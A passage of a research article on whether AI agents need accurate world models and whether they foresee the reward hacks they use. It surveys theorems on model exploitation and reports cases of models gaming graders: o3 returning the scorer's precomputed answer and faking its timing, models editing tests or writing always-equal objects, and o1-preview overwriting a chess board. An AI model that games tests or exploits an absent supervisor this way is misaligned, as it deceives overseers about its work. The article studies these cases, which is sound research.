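Real agents also rarely see the whole state. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds for such agents if the goals refer to the true states, even though an agent may be unable to tell which state it is in. This is possible because the goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts. It only has to place the right bet at the start, and it may achieve the goal without ever observing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result can fail. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal at all such goals and have no information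 about how the states change.

Goyal and Yadav conclude in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a model of how its observations develop. They study partly observed environments (POMDPs) that return to their starting point after each episode, which makes it possible to recreate the same history and probe the agent again. Approximate resets add a small, bounded error but greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

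Reward hacking may require only a model of observations. The agent with the magic box, for instance, only has to predict what its camera will show. The assumption about resets is more of an obstacle, because developers can restart a simulated warehouse as often as they like but can't restore a supervisor's trust after she has seen forty open recounts.

### Adapting to changed conditions

A planner needs to know what will happen if it acts, which can differ from what usually accompanies the action, as in the logs of quiet and busy nights. Nayebi shows that the recovered probabilities describe what will happen if the agent acts, as long as its choice of action is an intervention on the environment. They aren't generally enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether last night's report would have been lower if the agent had acted differently, but the agent doesn't need those answers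 to predict what its actions will do tonight.

The theorem leaves out one kind of causal knowledge that could matter. Suppose the supervisor has a warning light on her desk, and the light and the number of reported mismatches always change together. The agent may predict perfectly what both will be after each of its actions and still not know whether the number controls the light or the light controls the number. It needs to know this to predict the report only once a technician tapes over the sensor or fixes the light at green.

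In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes like this must have learned a causal model of its environment. Their result, like the later theorem, limits the agent's worst regret rather than its average. From the two results, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

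Reward tampering often changes conditions in this way, because it breaks the usual connection between the world and the report. An agent that knows the report is calculated from the scale readings can predict what false readings would do even if it has never had access to the scales, while an agent that knows only how its familiar actions turn out can't. Adapting to altered conditions therefore seems to be better evidence of foresight than completing many tasks under stable ones.

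### From the theorem to the grader

Richens and colleagues point out that the world model recoverable from an agent becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long-term goals, which is also when reward hacking becomes a concern. They see this as an opportunity for oversight, since people could extract the model and use it to check the agent's plans. The result might also seem to mean that a competent agent must know about its unintended routes to reward.

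That inference requires the grader to be part of the environment the theorem covers. For Cohen's chess program, the theorem shows only that the program must have an accurate model of the board. A theorist could add the computer and its operators to the state, but the theorem would then apply only if the agent were competent at goals that involve them, and excellent chess is no evidence of that. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test.

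An agent with a single objective needs far less knowledge than a general one. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an optimal policy for one reward reveals about an otherwise unknown environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy reveals 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, which is enough to name the best action in each state but not to specify what all hundred combinations of state and action would lead to.

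High reward is much better evidence that an agent knows about a shortcut when the task is nearly impossible to do honestly. An optimal agent must know about any unintended route that yields more reward, provided that optimality is judged against policies that use those routes. But real agents only come close to optimal, and they can do that without knowing about a route that adds little reward. In the warehouse, honest work earns 0.9 and interference can earn 0.96 on average, so an agent that knows nothing about interference can still get within 6.25% of the best possible reward. If honest work earned 0.1, the same agent would fall about 90% short.

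The theorem also assumes that nothing is irreversible, which excludes routes where a failed attempt can't be undone. If operators would permanently switch off the agent after a failed attempt to edit the nightly program, the agent couldn't return to its starting point and make the many attempts at the same action that the proof's bets require. The assumption that probabilities never change excludes operators who become more suspicious over time. The theorem is therefore least useful for routes that must work the first time, even though foresight matters most for those routes.

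The theorem is much more informative about ordinary software work. Suppose that the warehouse agent also maintains the nightly program, and that its tasks include making the program skip damaged records, repairing it when it skips too many and testing it with locked shelves. These tasks depend on the same mechanisms as the exploit. To choose correctly between honest work and an interference that succeeds with a probability of 0.95, the agent needs an estimate above 0.875, so it can tolerate an error of up to 0.075. With δ = 0.1, the bound guarantees this accuracy at a depth of only 20. A coding agent that constantly edits, runs and repairs tests is in a similar position when its work is graded by tests. However, the theorem covers a single environment, so it does not establish whether knowledge of one company's tests carries over to another's.

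Even when an agent must have a world model, it may not use it. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. An observer extracts the model by giving the agent goals that require it. The agent might competently lower the report's number if told to, but never consider doing so while correcting records. EleutherAI's coding models, which rarely learned to exploit their grader until researchers told them to look for exploits, may have been agents of this kind.

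### Good performance from an incoherent map

Some systems perform well even though their world models seem badly wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed legal turns and found valid routes between places. Judged by performance alone, they would have seemed to have learned the map.

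The researchers then checked whether the networks' predictions were consistent with any single map. Two routes should allow the same onward journeys if they end at the same junction, and different ones if they don't. The networks often broke both rules. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' output contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets. Many of the networks' journeys also failed when the researchers forced occasional detours.

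This does not contradict the theorem, which requires success at bets on every transition. The networks could complete one kind of journey under normal conditions, but the detours showed that they did not meet that requirement. However, people usually judge AI systems by whether they complete a task under normal conditions, and the Manhattan networks show that a system can do so even when its model is far from accurate.

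In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the simulated orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. The network seemed to have learned shortcuts that worked for orbits but were of little use for the related task of predicting forces. An agent with similar knowledge of a warehouse might predict every recount correctly and still be wrong about how a lock affects the report.

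Both studies used small networks trained on a single kind of data, so they are weak evidence about large models trained on manuals, maps and physics textbooks. Some networks in the Manhattan study trained on random wandering instead of efficient journeys. Their implied maps were much more coherent and they handled detours better, presumably because their training data showed where inefficient turns lead.

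## What happens when an agent plans with an inaccurate model

The false streets in the Manhattan networks' implied map rarely caused errors because the networks kept to the kinds of journey they were trained on. A planner that searched the same map for the fastest route would tend to choose the false streets, because they can look like shortcuts.

If an agent's world model is least accurate about unintended routes to reward, its errors might protect people, because the agent would overlook those routes or fail when it tried them. But the errors might instead cause a different failure, in which the agent abandons its intended task for an exploit that works only in its model.

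### Why search favours overrated plans

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.9 by doing its job, and its model predicts this accurately because the agent has practiced it often. The agent also considers some plans it has never tried, each of which would actually earn 0.5. The model's estimates for these plans are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.15.

With 10 untried plans, the best-looking one appears to be worth 0.73 on average. This rises to 0.88 with 100 plans and 0.99 with 1,000. An agent that considers 10 such plans has a 4% chance of finding one that looks better than doing its job, while an agent that considers 1,000 has a 98% chance. When the second agent follows such a plan, it expects about 0.99 but gets 0.5.

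The overestimate in this example comes from the search, which picks out the plans the model happens to overrate most, even though the model has no overall tendency to overestimate. A plan can look good because it is good or because the model overrates it, and when good plans are rare, a longer search mostly finds more of the overrated ones.

### An agent trained inside its own simulation

The best-known demonstration is an experiment in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). It used a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100.

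Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a neural network on them to predict what would happen next, including whether the agent would die. They used this network as a simulation in place of the game, and trained a small controller with an evolutionary algorithm to survive in it as long as possible.

In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or that made fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks usually fail in the real game, because they take the agent into situations unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller could also read the simulation's hidden internal state, which made the simulation's weaknesses easier to find.

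A setting called temperature controlled how random the simulation was:

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller that did best in the simulation did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. At the lowest temperature, it didn't need a trick because the simulated monsters never fired, whatever it did. More randomness in the simulation made the model's flaws harder to exploit, and the controller learned to dodge.

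The controller had only 1,088 adjustable parameters, but much newer planners have the same problem. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studied planners that search for actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal image. A typical one draws 300 action sequences at random, keeps the 30 with the closest predicted results, draws the next 300 from around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. In a task that required moving between two rooms through a door, the plan after 11 rounds solved 56% of problems. The plan after 30 rounds solved 39%, and the plan after 60 rounds solved 28%, although the predicted results kept getting closer to the goal.

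The effect varied a lot across the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. In the other six, the failure rate on such problems was at most 8%. The model's predicted cost was nearly useless for telling the bad plans from the good ones, which is unsurprising because the planner had selected both for a low predicted cost.

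The failures in the two-room task came from a mistake in the training data. The video frames showed the agent moving two units for every unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model therefore underestimated how far actions would move the agent, and the search found plans with oversized actions that exploited this error. Training the model further on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39% to 82%.

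A model may be accurate enough to compare ordinary plans but still guide a search poorly. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had one model rank sets of eight action sequences in a simulated maze. When the sequences came from recorded behaviour, the model picked the best one 27% of the time, against 12.5% for a random guess. When they came from a long search that used the same model, it picked the best one 12% of the time. The actions also ended up further from their target than the model had predicted, by an average of 1.9 for the recorded sequences and 17.4 for the searched ones. An agent could similarly judge exploits fairly well when somebody describes them to it, but badly when it finds them by searching its own model.

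### Errors in the reward and errors in the model

The VizDoom designers rewarded the agent for surviving, which is what they wanted, so the error was in the agent's predictions. Reward hacking can happen even when an agent predicts perfectly, because the designers have rewarded something other than what they wanted.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the second kind of error with a cleaning robot. The owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values each at 1. If the robot gets reward only for the attic, it will rank cleaning the attic (reward 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (reward 0), though the owner prefers the opposite (1 against 2). If the robot gets reward for both the attic and the bedroom, omitting the kitchen is safe in the limited sense that the robot never prefers a result the owner considers worse,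 although it is indifferent about the kitchen.

Their formal definition compares pairs of policies. Let J(π) be the value of policy π, meaning the discounted sum of rewards it earns on average. A true reward function R and a substitute R′ are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π).

In words, the true reward favours one policy and the substitute favours the other.

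*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the same definition for model exploitation, with transition models in place of reward functions. The reward is now fixed, T is the true transition model and T′ is the agent's. The two are exploitable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

Suppose the cleaning robot has the correct reward function, but its model predicts that the kitchen door is open when it is actually locked. The robot can clean the attic and the bedroom for a reward of 2, or clean the kitchen first and then the other two rooms for a predicted reward of 3. Because of this error, it chooses the second plan, waits at the locked door until its battery runs out, and earns nothing.

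An observer may find it hard to tell whether an agent has an inaccurate model or an incorrect reward function. The robot at the kitchen door might have mispredicted the lock, or its designers might have accidentally rewarded it for waiting there. The paper proves that whenever a model ranks two policies in the wrong order, some incorrect reward function would produce the same ranking with an accurate model. The converse is false. If reward depends only on which of two buttons an agent presses, an incorrect reward function can reverse the agent's preference, but a mistake about what happens after the press cannot.

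### When a wrong model must reverse a preference

The central theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is that any two transition models that rank a set of policies differently are exploitable on that set, provided it contains at least one policy together with every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. The theorem excludes trivial models, under which all policies have the same value.

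Two rankings can differ without contradicting each other if one has ties where the other doesn't. A coarse model might treat two policies as tied when one is better, as the robot with no reward for the kitchen treats some results as tied. According to the theorem, on a large set of policies, a model that is coarse in this way must also rank some worse policy above a better one.

The proof considers small adjustments to a policy. If an adjustment raises the policy's value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after the adjustment form a reversed pair. If no adjustment does this, the same changes are improvements under both models throughout a small region of policies. Because the value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends from the small region to all policies, so the two models would rank all policies the same way.

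The problem remains even if we consider only good policies, because the result still holds for the set of all policies whose value is within some small distance of the best. It also holds for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues had already proved the corresponding results for reward functions.

Skalse and colleagues also have a positive result for finite sets of policies. Whatever the true reward function is, some non-trivial substitute ranks the policies differently without reversing any preference. (The later paper adds a condition that their proof needed, which excludes some degenerate sets.) Such a substitute can be found by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite. Before the first preference reverses, the two policies must tie, and the reward function at that point is the substitute.

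This argument doesn't carry over to transition models. Rewards can be any numbers, and a policy's value is a linear function of them. Transition probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1, so a transition model can't be negated the way a reward function can, and a policy's value is generally a nonlinear function of these probabilities.

The paper gives a counterexample, which we can picture as a robot that moves between a red room and a blue room, starting in either with equal probability. It earns a reward of 1 each time it presses the left button in the red room or the right button in the blue room. It has three policies: press the correct button in both rooms, press left in both, or press the wrong button in both. However the robot moves between rooms, pressing the correct button always earns reward, pressing the wrong one never does, and always pressing left earns an amount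 in between on average. The three policies therefore rank in the same order under every transition model, so no two models can differ harmlessly in how the policies rank.

The counterexample refutes the general guarantee, but the robot in it is safe because no error in its model could lead it to the wrong choice. The paper leaves open the more useful question of which finite sets allow harmless errors.

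The theorems are also limited as a guide to real agents because they cover only finite environments in which the agent sees the whole state, and they count a reversal however small or rare it is. Nor do they show that an agent will act on a reversal, since two models can rank a pair of mediocre policies in opposite orders and still rank the same policy first. Skalse and colleagues similarly note that their own definition shows when hacking is possible but is far from showing that it will happen.

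### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance ε to set aside small reversals. Two models are ε-exploitable if one policy is better than another by more than ε under one model and worse by more than ε under the other. If rewards range from 0 to 1 per step, ε = 1 is the most an agent can earn in a single step.

The paper then proves that this can't happen, on any set of policies, as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is no greater than the safe horizon

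H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

Here γ is the discount factor and δ is the error of the agent's model. δ is the largest difference, across all states, actions and events, between the probability the model predicts and the true probability. It is 0 for a perfect model and 1 for a model that is completely wrong about some action.

For ε = 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model with one hundredth of the error.

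| Model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 0.1 | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Safe horizon for ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 16.5 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 | 37.4 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 32.6 | 105.6 |
| 0.0001 | 32.2 | 101 | 321.8 |

The proof uses an older result which bounds how much one policy's value can differ between two models. Writing h for the effective horizon, the largest possible difference is

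B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

If the agent's model overestimates the value of one policy by at most B and underestimates the other by at most B, then the first policy can't be better by more than B under the agent's model while the second is better by more than B under the accurate model. The safe horizon is the h at which B equals ε.

The following case reaches this limit exactly. A machine gives a reward of 1 at every step while it works. Pressing one button keeps it working, and pressing the other has a 1% chance of breaking it permanently. The agent's model swaps the two buttons, so the agent presses the harmful one. At an effective horizon of 11, it expects a total reward of 11 and gets 10. At an effective horizon of 101, the same error of one percentage point halves its reward, from the expected 101 to 50.5.

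How fast the accuracy requirement grows depends on whether the tolerance is a fixed amount. If the designers accept a reversal worth 10% of the largest possible total reward, the condition becomes h ≤ 1 + 1/(9δ). The horizon can then be about 12 with an error of 0.01 and about 1,112 with an error of 0.0001.

The guarantee is weaker for unfamiliar routes than the table suggests, because δ measures the worst error for any action in any state, including actions the agent has never taken. A model can be nearly perfect for the actions the agent usually takes and completely wrong about one it has never taken. In that case δ is 1 and the safe horizon is 1 + ε, or two steps for ε = 1. A planner that looks further ahead than its safe horizon may still do well, because the formula only guarantees safety below that horizon.

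The horizon also affects Cohen's argument about the camera. A far-sighted agent has more to gain from finding out whether it can tamper with its reward, but errors in its model can also mislead it over more steps.

### Being right about what affects reward

An overall measure of error like δ can also make a model look worse than it is. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited capacity should model only what matters for its decisions. Planners often evaluate an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever it leads. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of value functions if this calculation always gives the same result with either model.

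Suppose a robot's next move will take it to the left-hand room, but its model predicts the right-hand room, and both rooms are worth 10. The model is completely wrong about the move (δ = 1), but the robot still calculates the move's value correctly and loses nothing.

So an agent's model can be badly wrong about the world and still be accurate enough for reward hacking. We can't infer that an agent is harmless just because it makes mistakes about things that don't affect its reward.

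However, a model that is value equivalent for familiar behaviour can be wrong about everything else. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 combinations of state and action. If the agent always takes the same action in each state, its model can be value equivalent for that policy while being correct about only 20 combinations and arbitrary about the other 80. In the two-room example, suppose the left-hand room now contains a computer that controls the reward. The rooms would no longer be equally valuable, and because of its old mistake, the robot would miss a route to more reward.

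Grimm and colleagues prove that the more policies and value functions a model must be accurate for, the fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, in which an agent needs an accurate model because it must succeed at many different goals.

MuZero's model is of this value-equivalent type, and its search partly makes up for the model's gaps. According to *What model does MuZero learn?*, the learned policy steers the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. This makes MuZero less likely to choose a plan that works only in its model, but presumably also less likely to discover a route to reward that would really work but is very different from its usual play.

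### Failed attempts, missed routes and feedback

We can now return to the agent that earns 0.9 by doing its job and give it one unintended route that really works and earns 0.96. With a perfect model it would always take this route. With errors of the same size as before, its choice depends on how many worthless plans it also considers:

| Worthless plans considered | Takes the route that works | Tries a worthless plan | Does its job |
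|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | – | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 2% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 56% | under 1% |

The errors protect people to some extent. With no worthless plans to consider, the agent underrates the working route a third of the time and does its job instead. When it considers a thousand plans, it successfully exploits its reward less than half the time, but it also almost never does its job, because some worthless plan nearly always looks better.

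Whether a failed attempt does any harm depends on what the agent did. The controller that relied on fireballs vanishing only lost a game. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), a follow-up to the theorem paper, mentions a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and dragged the person along as it kept driving. That accident was not reward hacking, but it shows why an inaccurate model is poor protection against harm. If an agent disables a safety check because it wrongly predicts a higher score, the system loses that safeguard even though the score does not rise.

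Feedback can correct these errors, but it works better on overestimates, because the agent tries the plans it overrates. In the example with a thousand worthless plans, an average of about four look better than honest work. If attempts carry no penalty and reveal each plan's true value, the agent will discard those four after a few tries. It will then settle on the working route 66% of the time and on its job 34% of the time. But if it underrates the working route, it never tries it and never learns of its mistake. So when failures carry no penalty, underrating the working route can keep the agent from the exploit long after it has discarded the worthless plans. If people switch the agent off after its first failure, the errors have prevented a successful exploit, though not whatever damage the attempt did.

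Planners often get feedback during a task too, by carrying out part of a plan, looking at the result and planning again. This helps only if the agent can still recover from its first mistake. In Tian and colleagues' two-room task, with the search stopped after ten rounds, the first plan solved 54% of problems, and making a second plan from where the first ended raised this to 88%. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports little difference between predicted and actual reward on one control task, and suggests this is because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

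Developers can also make the agent pessimistic, so that it lowers its estimate of a plan when its model's prediction is uncertain. If the agent in the example subtracts 0.3 from its estimate of every untried plan, it does its job about 94% of the time, even when it considers a thousand worthless plans. This pessimism protects people far better than the model's errors do, but the agent also rejects most new plans that would have been good.

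Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose to repair the model instead. Their method generates pairs of imagined action sequences, mostly in regions where the model is uncertain, and an evaluator chooses the more realistic sequence in each pair. The method then adjusts the model to agree with those choices. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of moves the model predicted correctly from 88% to 97%. A program with access to the true rules made the choices, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do.

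When people compare an agent's attempts, the wording of the question determines which error their answers correct. Suppose a model lets the agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. A person asked which attempt is better at the task may choose the one that goes through the wall, which reinforces the model's mistake, while a person asked which attempt is more realistic will reject it.

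However, repairing the model does not fix a flawed reward. If the designers' reward can be hacked, an agent with a repaired model will waste fewer attempts on exploits that fail and be better at recognising the ones that work.

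## Whether current AI agents foresee the exploits they use

The exploits that today's agents attempt are evidence of what they can predict, because an agent with a poor world model tries exploits that fail and misses ones that would work. Unlike game-playing programs, many language models also write out their reasoning before they act (their "chain of thought"), so researchers can check whether a model expected the result it got.

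### Signs of foresight

Five things would suggest that an agent foresaw an exploit and didn't just stumble on it:

- The agent uses the exploit although nothing similar has earned it reward before.
- Its reasoning predicts the result before it acts.
- It investigates the grader, for example by reading the scoring program.
- It finds a way round when something blocks the exploit.
- The exploit works the first time.

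The strength of any evidence that an agent foresaw an exploit depends on what the agent learned in training. Suppose an agent acting blindly would find a working exploit in one attempt out of a thousand, while an agent that understands its grader would find one in nine attempts out of ten. Success on the first attempt is then 900 times as likely for the agent that understands. But if training has already rewarded similar exploits, an agent acting from habit might succeed in six attempts out of ten, which makes success only 1.5 times as likely for the agent that understands. Developers of the leading models keep their training methods secret, so outsiders usually can't tell which case applies.

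An agent can know that the user would object to a shortcut and still be wrong about whether it will work, so this knowledge does not show that the agent foresaw the result.

### Cheating on programming tasks

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports cheating by recent models on software development and AI research tasks set by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one collection of tasks, HCAST, and in at least 30% on another, RE-Bench, including every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, which made the program easier to bypass and may have put the idea of bypassing it in the model's context. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and different software connected the model to its tools.

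In one task, o3 had to write a very fast program to carry out a calculation. The scoring program worked out the right answer, ran o3's program, timed it and compared the two answers. o3 wrote a program that found and returned the answer the scorer had already worked out, and prevented the scorer from measuring the true running time. Its comments in the code give a fairly detailed and correct prediction of what the scorer would do at each stage. o3 also noted there that the program would do the calculation properly if run outside the scorer.

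*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a run in which o3 chose this kind of shortcut immediately. o3's first version crashed because of a bug in how it handled data types, and its second version worked. So o3 had correctly predicted how the scorer would behave but not how its own code would, and it fixed the mistake after one failure.

Many other attempts failed outright. Failed exploits don't produce high scores, so METR found them by reading every run in the groups of tasks where it had already noticed impossibly high scores. In many runs of a task based on programming contests, the agent assumed it could read stored answers and wrote code to fetch them, but there were none. METR still counted these runs as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behaviour. A habit learned in environments where the answers were available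 would produce this mistake, whereas an agent that checked first would have avoided it.

Older reasoning models had shown some of the same signs. Researchers at Palisade told several models to win at chess against a powerful program, and o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes replaced their opponent with a dummy or overwrote the board with a winning position. It seems unlikely that either model had earned reward for those particular tricks. In another METR test, o1-preview had to speed up a script that trains a model. After a few failed attempts, it made the script copy an existing model and add random noise to the copy. The noise only made the copy look trained, so o1-preview had apparently predicted what a checker would look for.

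METR also asked o3 whether its plan for the fast calculation adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted. Instructions made little difference to how often o3 cheated on one task, which METR ran 20 times with each version of the prompt. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of the results. o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs with the original prompt and in 19 when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer likely intended, a difference that chance could easily produce. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 runs.

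These answers are good evidence that o3 can recognise what users want. They are weaker evidence of foresight, because METR asked the question after o3 had written its plan, and asked about the user, not the scorer. METR also points out that models get no reward for their scores on its tests. It takes the cheating as a sign that models learned to cheat in training and carried the behaviour over to similar tasks.

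### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating without interpreting a model's motives. It alters the tests in two existing collections of programming problems so that they contradict the instructions. For example, a problem might ask for a function that reports whether a number is prime, while one of the tests requires it to report that 7 isn't. The instructions take priority, so a model whose program passes every test must have cheated. The altered collections contain 103 short problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 larger ones from SWE-bench, which draws its problems from real software projects.

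When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench problems but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench ones. When the tests contradicted each other, it cheated on 54% of the SWE-bench problems. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected the test, tracked how many times it had been called, or produced objects that compared as equal to anything.

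The agents could easily predict the grader's behavior because they could read the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero. This fits the earlier point that an agent needs evidence about its grader, and suggests these models weren't guessing the altered values from general knowledge.

The experiments also bear on whether agents find a way round an obstacle. When agents could read the tests but not change them, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated much less, because editing the tests had been its main method. Other methods were still possible. On the contradictory SWE-bench problems, GPT-5 and o3 had used all four kinds of cheating, each kind in more than 14% of their successful attempts, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder had edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. A model that uses several methods has others left if one is blocked, although the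 experiment compared separate runs and didn't block an agent partway through one.

Most of the cheating didn't depend on feedback from failed submissions. Averaged over all the models, the cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench problems was 33% with a single submission and 38% with several. But an agent with the right tools can run the visible tests as often as it likes before it submits, so an agent that cheated successfully on its first submission may already have failed many times.

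If cheating depends on understanding, agents should cheat more successfully on software they understand better. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on altered versions of easy problems than on altered versions of hard ones, and suggest that even a shortcut may require an agent to spend time understanding the code.

However, an agent that knows how to cheat may choose not to. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated on 92% under a loose prompt and on 1% under a strict one, which told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. The strict prompt didn't remove any knowledge of the tests. It had much less effect on the SWE-bench problems, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%. But letting agents end those tasks by calling for a person reduced the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, though much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Without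 that option, an agent faced with an impossible test can only fail or cheat, so any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile, by the same arithmetic used earlier for the warehouse agent.

Differences in exploit rates between models are therefore hard to interpret as differences in foresight. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents long tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, tested 13 leading models and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training probably made it less willing to exploit its graders, since it would be strange if it understood them least of the 13.

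### Old gridworlds and new agents

Programming tasks resemble what these models practised in training, so exploits there may be habits. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested models on less familiar tasks. They used text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small puzzles that researchers designed in 2017 for reinforcement learning agents. The prompt gave the model the grid and the available actions but did not describe the goal or the rewards. Each puzzle has an observed reward, and some also have a hidden one that measures what the designers want.

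Çağatan and Zhao tested four models over 100 episodes each, and concluded that models exploit flawed rewards without any training on the task. The scores give a less clear picture:

| Puzzle | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Approximate maximum observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 | 50 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 | 50 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 | 55 |
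| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | 40 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 | 40 |

In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for entering arrow squares in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. In one episode, GPT-5-mini spent the last part of its run stepping on and off a single arrow. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but continued anyway. It earned less than half the observed reward of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps. If GPT-5-mini had correctly predicted the rewards of both routes, it would have had no reason to choose going back and forth.

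Tomato Watering contains a bucket that makes every tomato look watered, which is a form of input tampering. GPT-5-mini's observed reward was nearly four times its hidden reward, so it benefited from the bucket. But it scored 13, and an agent that understood the bucket could have scored close to 55.

In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a penalised square, but the penalty affects the observed reward only if a supervisor is present. An agent that calculated its reward would take the short path only when the supervisor was absent. All four models preferred the short path in both cases, so they benefited from the supervisor's absence but apparently didn't take it into account.

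A model can also look safe because it has misunderstood its environment. Safe Interruptibility tests whether an agent resists being switched off, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score because it mistook the switch-off square for an object to collect. It walked straight into the square and, after shutting down, concluded that it must have picked the object up.

So in these puzzles the models exploited rewards without earlier practice but showed few of the other signs. They did so partly because nobody told them the intended goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. The missing instructions don't fully explain the exploitation, though, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking got 48 without being told.

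The researchers then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on four of the puzzles. Before training, all the models scored near the minimum and showed no comparable gap between the two rewards. After training on Boat Race, the two largest models earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward of about 0, because they settled on the loop. On Absent Supervisor, the largest model earned an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. Encouraging the models to explore delayed this outcome but didn't prevent it. Neither a longer memory nor more precise credit for individual steps helped.

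Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence. A model that can read the grid heads for the nearest reward, training reinforces this behaviour, and the model never tries the better route. In another puzzle, most of the models learned to walk into the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. Reaching either one ends the episode, and drowning quickly incurred fewer penalty points than wandering about. The models arrived at these exploits, or failures, by trial and error.

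The coding models that EleutherAI trained, by contrast, rarely learned exploits from training alone. The size of the search may explain the difference. Random steps in a small grid soon produce the loop, but small variations on an honest program rarely fool a grader.

### A measurement that depends on cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't settle on a figure:

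| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
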